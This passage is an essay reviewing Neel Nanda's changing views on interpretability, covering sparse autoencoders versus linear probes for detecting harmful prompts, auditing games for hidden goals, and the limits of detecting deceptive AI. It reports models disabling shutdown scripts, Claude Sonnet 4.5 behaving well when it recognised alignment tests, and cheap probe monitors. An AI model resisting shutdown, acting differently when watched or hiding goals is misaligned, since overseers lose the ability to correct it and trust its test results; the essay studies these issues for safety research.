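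The comparison was unfair to SAEs in one respect, because the linear probe also benefited from a data fix that the SAE had prompted. In an early version, one of the best latents for telling harmful from harmless prompts turned out to respond to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team fixed the data, but was not sure it would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone.

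The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unseen jailbreaks, which is probably where Rob Wiblin got the figure when he put it to Nanda on 80,000 Hours that probes detect harmful intentions 99.9% of the time. Nanda answered that this was "technically true" but that people would be more impressed than they should be. If it is the same number, "technically true" is too generous, because the score is an AUROC. It measures the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one, not the share of harmful prompts it catches. Even a probe that did catch 99.9% of harmful prompts could raise mostly false alarms. If one prompt in 10,000 were harmful and the probe wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others, it would raise about ten false alarms for every harmful prompt it caught.

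Nanda raised different cautions. He said the probe detects that the prompt is harmful, which is not the same as the model intending harm. He also said that people write jailbreaks to defeat refusals, and hardly anyone has yet had the chance to write one that defeats a probe.

A single task could have happened to suit SAEs badly. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which Nanda also co-wrote, covered 113 datasets, with questions ranging from whether a headline made the front page to whether one sentence implies another. The researchers tested whether adding SAE probes would help someone who already had five standard kinds of probe. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data. This avoids the easy mistake of trying dozens of SAEs, reporting the one with the best test score and concluding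 that SAEs are better.

With plenty of clean data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers had expected SAEs to help when data was poor, so they cut the training set to as few as two examples and made one class as rare as 5%. Adding SAEs did not meaningfully improve average performance there either. In separate direct comparisons, an SAE probe did no better than ordinary logistic regression when the researchers flipped up to half the labels, and often did worse when they changed the kind of text.

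They also looked at why. In one task, probes learned to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences and were then tested on sentences in another language. The SAE probe relied on eight latents, including one that responded to mentions of living rooms and another that responded to "objects and materials related to scientific experiments". Keeping only the most relevant latent slightly improved the result on the new sentences. So a latent can have a readable label and still correlate with the target only by accident in the training data, which undermines the original reason for expecting SAE probes to generalise.

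In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni's team said its results had become "substantially more negative" since an earlier post. The researchers had wanted SAEs to do well, but promising gains kept disappearing once they tried hard to find a strong baseline. Earlier reports of success that lacked such a baseline deserve some suspicion.

Smith and colleagues said that their own result would not have been enough to change course, but it was enough when combined with other groups' negative results on probing, steering models and making them forget dangerous knowledge. The team made basic SAE research a lower priority, while keeping SAEs as one tool among several. Nanda later said he had written the announcement somewhat provocatively to shift the field, and that people had misread it as a claim that SAEs don't work.

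### Searching without knowing what for

All these tests used probes trained on labelled examples of what they were meant to detect. SAEs need no labels, and Nanda thought in 2025 that they were most useful when researchers don't know what to label.

His favourite example was an auditing game that Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran in 2025. They trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged several teams to discover it, some with access to an SAE and some without. Most teams succeeded, and one with an SAE won. The winning team's member in New York finished before the other members, on the Pacific coast, had started work, so those members formed a separate team, which did less well.

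The result shows that a skilled auditor can find a hidden goal with an SAE, but not how much the SAE contributed. There were too few teams to separate the tool's effect from that of the people using it, and the colleagues on the Pacific coast presumably had the same SAE. Semantic search, a much simpler technique, was also a good baseline in the game.

Nanda's other example has better comparisons, because the problem already had established methods and measures. Researchers used SAEs to generate hypotheses about what attracts readers, based on newspaper headlines and a record of which ones people clicked on. He reported that SAEs were better, faster and cheaper than the existing methods. In a simpler auditing game that he supervised, a model learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. SAEs recovered the word a decent fraction of the time, but so did several other techniques,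 including some that don't use the model's internals.

The negative results therefore matter less to people who only ever wanted SAEs for discovering unknown concepts. Nanda said these people should be much happier with how things went than those who had hoped for improvements across the board. Some defenders of SAEs argue that they may overtake probes in a year or two if researchers keep working on them. Nanda said this could be true but was unfalsifiable, and he thought a method likely to be useful in two years should probably be doing something useful already.

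### "A big convert to probes"

When Nanda discussed probes in 2023, it was mostly to warn that they are correlational and can find information the model never uses. Even when describing Gurnee's paper, he said that the probing was more Gurnee's influence and that he was "much more interested in the case studies". In 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called a "really boring technique" that works.

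Nanda had not found an answer to his old objection, that a probe may find information the model doesn't use, but the objection matters less for the new purpose. Reverse-engineering a model requires knowing whether it uses that information, while monitoring for requests about bioweapons only requires detecting them reliably. In the jailbreak experiment, the model often helped even though it internally represented the prompt as harmful. The probe was useful because it could detect that representation even when the model didn't refuse.

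Probes also add little computation, because they read activations that the model already computes. Nanda pointed out that a monitor that cost as much to run as Gemini, Google's main model, would double the budget Google needs for Gemini. He suggested letting a probe screen everything and sending only the most suspicious 1% to a second language model to check carefully, which would cut the cost of that second model about a hundredfold. This works only if the probe ranks the dangerous cases in the top 1%, since the second model never sees the rest. He also cited work by Hoagy Cunningham at Anthropic, who found that probes work well on frontier models for serious risks such as help with bioweapons.

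Smith and colleagues noted that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for dangerous behaviour, had also found linear probes better than SAE probes at detecting deception. But probes depend on accurate labels, and lies are much harder to label than requests for bomb recipes, because a model that says something false may simply be wrong. Nanda imagined a dataset of deception in which 30% of the examples were really honest mistakes, and thought that an SAE might reveal the problem.

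## 2025 to 2026: practical usefulness as the test, and advice on careers

In July 2025 Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he used to see a low chance of interpretability being "an incredibly big deal" and now saw a high chance of it being "a medium big deal". He no longer saw a realistic way to understand a model well enough to give the guarantees some people wanted, though he still thought the attempt had been worth making.

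One reason is that models do many things in parallel. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model looks up the fact, but Nanda expects cruder rules to push towards "basketball" as well, because the word "Jordan" makes that answer more likely and basketball is a common sport. Other rules keep the answer in English. A full explanation would have to cover all of these. He compared that level of detail to knowing that someone is talking 1% faster than usual because they slept badly.

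The directions that researchers find are also noisy. Someone who thinks they have found the direction for refusing a request has found that direction plus "a bunch of jitter". This is good enough for predicting whether the model will refuse, but not for anything very precise. For some of the most important concepts, such as deception, nobody has known correct answers to check against, since lies are hard to tell from honest mistakes.

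### Why interpretability can't rule out deception

In 2023 Nanda hoped that researchers would one day audit models for deception by examining their algorithms. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he wrote that he did not expect current lines of research, in interpretability or elsewhere, to produce highly reliable safety checks for superintelligent systems.

A researcher could declare a model free of deception only by knowing that the parts nobody understands are too small to contain any. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he did not expect anyone to reach that level of understanding. Findings from one model may also not apply to another. He would not be surprised if reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, represented deception differently from ordinary ones. He didn't think any other method could give a guarantee either, and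 compared demanding one to asking for proof that a particular human will never betray you.

Nanda's alternative is a portfolio of imperfect methods. If one model in ten is deceptive and a check catches 90% of deceptive models without flagging any honest ones, a model that passes still has about a 1.1% chance of being deceptive. Passing a second check that is just as good and fails independently lowers the chance to about 0.1%. If both checks miss the same models, the second adds nothing, so the portfolio helps only if its methods fail in different ways. This is one reason he likes probes, which read activations while most other monitors read text.

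This is a smaller retreat from his 2023 position than it sounds, because even then he treated success at auditing as a matter of degree. He no longer hopes that understanding could become complete enough for a clean result to settle the question.

### Success on a real task

Nanda used to think that a model's algorithm was a ground truth and that researchers should measure how closely they had approximated it. By 2025 he was less convinced. As evidence, he preferred to see a method succeed against good baselines on a measurable task that people outside the field would accept as real. The task's purpose is to help separate true claims from false ones, so it doesn't have to be useful in itself.

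One success Nanda admired was work by Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues on AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess system. They found chess problems that it could solve and grandmasters could not, then built a curriculum to teach the grandmasters the concept it was using. The grandmasters felt they had learned something new. Nanda knew of no other case in which researchers had extracted superhuman knowledge from a model.

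He used his own paper *A Toy Model of Universality* as a warning. It is about how tiny networks learn group composition, which generalises adding on a clock to operations such as combining two symmetries of a square to get a third. Nanda started with a complicated hypothesis, found what looked like good evidence for it and published. A second paper showed that he had been partly right but had missed important things. A third gave a more rigorous, unified account, according to which both earlier papers were partly right but had missed important things. Nanda thinks he believes the third, "but I'm not entirely sure".

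The episode shows how easily evidence for one explanation can also fit another that nobody has thought of. It is a weaker argument for using real tasks as the test, because all three papers tried to explain networks that already gave the right answers. It is hard to see which outside task would have decided between their explanations. Nanda describes the improvement as coming from more rigorous work on the mechanism.

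His other cautionary example was ROME, a method from David Bau's group for editing a fact in a language model. The group edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the change carried over to related questions. When asked how to get to the tower, the model gave train directions to Rome.

Nanda pointed out that the researchers might not have replaced the fact, even though it looks as if they did. He thinks of factual knowledge as a rough database in the model's early layers. An editor could delete the Paris record and write a new one for Rome, or could keep the Paris record and add ten Rome records that outweigh it.

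For example, suppose the original record adds 5 to the score for "Paris" whenever the Eiffel Tower comes up. A true replacement would add 5 to "Rome" instead, while ten extra records would add 50 to "Rome" and leave the 5 for "Paris" in place. With either edit, the model outputs "Rome" when asked where the tower is. But suppose a user writes that they love the Eiffel Tower and then asks where Barack Obama was born, and the correct city scores 20. The model would answer correctly after a true replacement, but would answer "Rome" after the ten records were added. Nanda said later work had found this kind of mistake in edited models.

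He sees the same problem in research on unlearning, which tries to make models forget dangerous knowledge. He suggested that the field rename itself "knowledge suppression", because a model can appear to have forgotten something that it still stores. This matters for safety because undoing suppression is much easier than recreating knowledge that is gone.

ROME also shows a weakness in Nanda's new standard. Success on a task supports an explanation only if the rival explanations predict failure. Asking the edited model for directions was a reasonable practical test, and the model passed it. The mistake became clear only when someone asked a question for which the two explanations predicted different answers.

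### Pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025 Nanda's team set out these views as a research programme in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team recommended that each project have a "North Star", a goal that matters for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well, and a proxy task that measures progress towards it on today's models. Researchers should try the simplest methods first. They can also explore out of curiosity, but after a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, they should look for a task that confirms what they think they found. The team thought it would have progressed much faster in 2024 if it had judged SAEs by such tasks instead of by how well they reconstructed activations.

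The team's main example came from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it did. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic tried to suppress this recognition with a steering vector made from a single pair of contrasting prompts. In its simplest form, such a vector is the difference between the activations on the two prompts:

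v = x(prompt that looks like a test) − x(prompt that looks like real use)

Subtracting a multiple of the vector v from the model's activations as it runs weakens whatever distinguishes the first prompt from the second. With v subtracted, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved about 8% of the time. SAEs had taken the field far more work but did no better than this simple method.

The 8% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use. The subtraction removed only part of the awareness, and Nanda's team called today's alignment tests highly contrived. Subtracting the vector may also have caused some of the bad behaviour, if the vector contained concepts related to misalignment. The team didn't think this had happened, but said researchers should check for it. Either way, the original 0% was untrustworthy because the model had been recognising the tests.

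Lindsey's result fits the programme better than his way of working does. He finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research, and his team usually picks an interesting behaviour and follows its curiosity. Nanda's team lists the evaluation-awareness work as an example of the programme's approach. Nanda's team thinks Lindsey's group can do good work under looser rules than most researchers can. That may be true, but then the programme's best example is poor evidence that the stricter rules produce better work.

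A project by Nanda's own team better illustrates trying simple methods first. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, had found that models sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut them down, even when the prompt told them to allow the shutdown. Nanda worried that this might be real self-preservation. His colleague Rajamanoharan read the model's written reasoning and suspected that the model was confused, because it had also been told to finish a set of maths problems and could not do so if it was shut down. To test this, he added to the prompt that allowing shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems. The resistance disappeared, and the team ended the investigation without looking at the model's activations.

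That was strong evidence about Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model he tested, but Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt. The method also works only if people can read the model's reasoning. In July 2025 Nanda guessed that readable reasoning would remain valuable for another one to three years, after which models might reason in lists of numbers or scheme without writing it down.

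### Replies from both sides

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the older goal within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Nanda was among those who commented on a draft. Gao compared pragmatic methods to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a proper debugger, which reveals many wrong assumptions at once. He also argued that AGI will probably look very different from current models, and that someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working.

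Gao thinks researchers can measure progress on the ambitious approach too. Redwood's 2022 circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 Small had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, and the circuits pass a slightly stricter test. But his team trained new models designed to have simple circuits, while Redwood studied an existing model. Gao expects the methods to extend to existing models, and his next target is an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018.

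One commenter thought that full understanding was unattainable, because being certain of even one answer about a model requires ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in it. If researchers settle for a well-supported answer, the commenter saw little reason to call the work ambitious rather than pragmatic. I doubt Gao can answer this without giving up the word "fully", though his smaller circuits would be useful either way.

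Richard Ngo, another commenter, objected to the December statement because he thought planning research around its expected impact steers people away from important discoveries. He argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would be good for, least of all within ten years. Rohin Shah, Nanda's manager, replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from the incremental work Ngo was criticising. Nanda's team had conceded in an appendix that an objection like Ngo's might be right. Its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work the field needs. They want some researchers to keep doing it, but believe too many already do because it is more fun.

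The undated post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a related complaint. Interpretability methods take extra effort, but under the pragmatic approach they compete with methods that don't examine the model's internals. The research that survives is then whatever outperforms those methods, whether or not it improves anyone's understanding of the model.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more optimistic than Nanda. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he bet that within five to ten years researchers would have an "MRI for AI", a scan that reliably diagnoses problems even in very advanced models. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. As evidence of progress, Amodei cited the 30 million features Anthropic had found in one medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. By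 that estimate, Anthropic had found at most 3% of the model's concepts. Anthropic's goal is still compatible with Nanda's argument, because a scan that detects most problems can miss a deceptive model.

Other critics thought the field had already received too much attention. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) concluded that years of effort had failed to provide insight into how AI behaves. They pointed to the DeepMind team's decision to work less on SAEs, which they wrongly described in one version of the article as a retreat from mechanistic interpretability as a whole. Their conclusion is too sweeping, given that researchers have used model internals to find a hidden goal and to expose a misleading safety test. But Nanda agrees with them that the field put too much into SAEs and ambitious reverse engineering.

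### Advice on careers

Nanda's career advice comes from his own path and his mentoring. In his second interview with 80,000 Hours, he told listeners to take it with "a mountain of salt" and credited his success mostly to luck, because he had joined a tiny field just before it grew. The people he mentored had also passed a demanding application process, so their success is weak evidence of how much his advice helped.

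In 2023 Nanda, who had written a guide for newcomers to interpretability, said that enjoyment and personal fit multiply productivity. Two years later he still thought fit mattered, and told 80,000 Hours that he would be much less effective in another field because quick feedback motivates him. But he also thought that interpretability attracts more than its share of people because it is so fascinating. He suggested that anyone who would be just as happy elsewhere should probably choose a more neglected area, such as AI control, which looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their users.

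For those who choose interpretability, he recommends doing the ARENA coding tutorials, then picking an interesting paper, replicating it and trying to extend it. Reading 20 papers first is a common mistake. A beginner who drops a project after two weeks because it was a bad idea has still learned something. The math they need is mostly linear algebra and basic probability, with a little information theory and vector calculus.

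Nanda also advises people to increase their "luck surface area", meaning the number of ways a good opportunity could reach them. He once made himself write a blog post every day for a month, which helped him get over his perfectionism and led to him meeting his partner. He also filmed himself reading a famous interpretability paper for three hours, posted the video unedited and got about 30,000 views. He took on leading his team in the same spirit, reasoning that he could step down if it went badly.

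Nanda advises people who send cold emails to put their request and their most impressive work at the top, because the reader may stop at any point. He often answers an email if he can do it within a minute. He also says it is usually better to write to a paper's first author or a recent hire than to a famous professor, because junior people have more time and can often help just as well.

Nanda was enthusiastic about learning with language models, which in July 2025 he compared to "a bunch of not-very-competent interns". He suggested that learners explain a paper to the model in their own words and ask what they missed, since it is hard for them to tell whether they have understood a paper from reading a summary. Because models tend to flatter, he tells the model that a friend wants brutally honest criticism. He also gives one model's answer to another and asks it to find the flaws. Agents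 can now do far more research than the comparison with interns suggests, so his advice on what to delegate is more out of date than his advice on how to learn.

He did expect some of this change. He told 80,000 Hours that if AI makes research and coding labour cheap, computing power will become the bottleneck, which should favour interpretability, since it needs relatively little compute. But a misaligned AI could sabotage safety research, and this would be harder to notice in work that depends on judgement. He thought knowing how to work in a huge codebase shared by hundreds of engineers would stay valuable longer than most programming skills.

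Nanda sees a PhD as a place to learn, and thinks people should leave when something better comes along. He persuaded Josh Engels to drop out a few years early and join his team, though he admits he is biased about whether this was the right call. He thinks a PhD has a real advantage for people who want to set their own research agenda, because companies often allow less freedom. He thinks the supervisor's quality matters a great deal in either setting, and suggests asking a potential supervisor's current students or staff about them in private.

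At Google DeepMind, Nanda learned that a large company doesn't automatically adopt every good idea. Nobody's job is to search the whole company for missed opportunities, so some safety measures that no one opposes will happen only if a safety team pushes for them. The people who decide what goes into a product want to know whether a technique works, whether it harms ordinary use, and what it costs to run and build. Nanda's example was an imaginary "Golden Rule Gemini", with its concept of ethical behaviour permanently turned up. The extra computation would be tiny, but engineers would have to change highly optimised code that many other teams rely on. A classifier that only reads the model's output would meet less resistance.

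Wiblin asked Nanda about a claim by Beth Barnes, of the evaluation group METR, that technical people who join AI companies to influence big decisions often lack the skills to do so. Nanda partly agreed. At DeepMind, a few senior people such as Shah deal with the decision-makers, and most other safety researchers contribute by giving them evidence and working code. He recommends joining companies that care less about safety only to people who can navigate an organisation and keep their own views when colleagues disagree.

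In 2023 Nanda worried that publishing could help companies build more powerful models, but he later took a more relaxed view. He said that safety work which doesn't advance capabilities at all is probably bad safety work, because safety work aims to make models do what people want, which is commercially useful. He judges work by whether it advances safety more than it advances capabilities in general. By this standard, his earlier example of his research on induction heads would still be a problem if it did inspire a new architecture, because it would have helped make models more capable without making them any safer.
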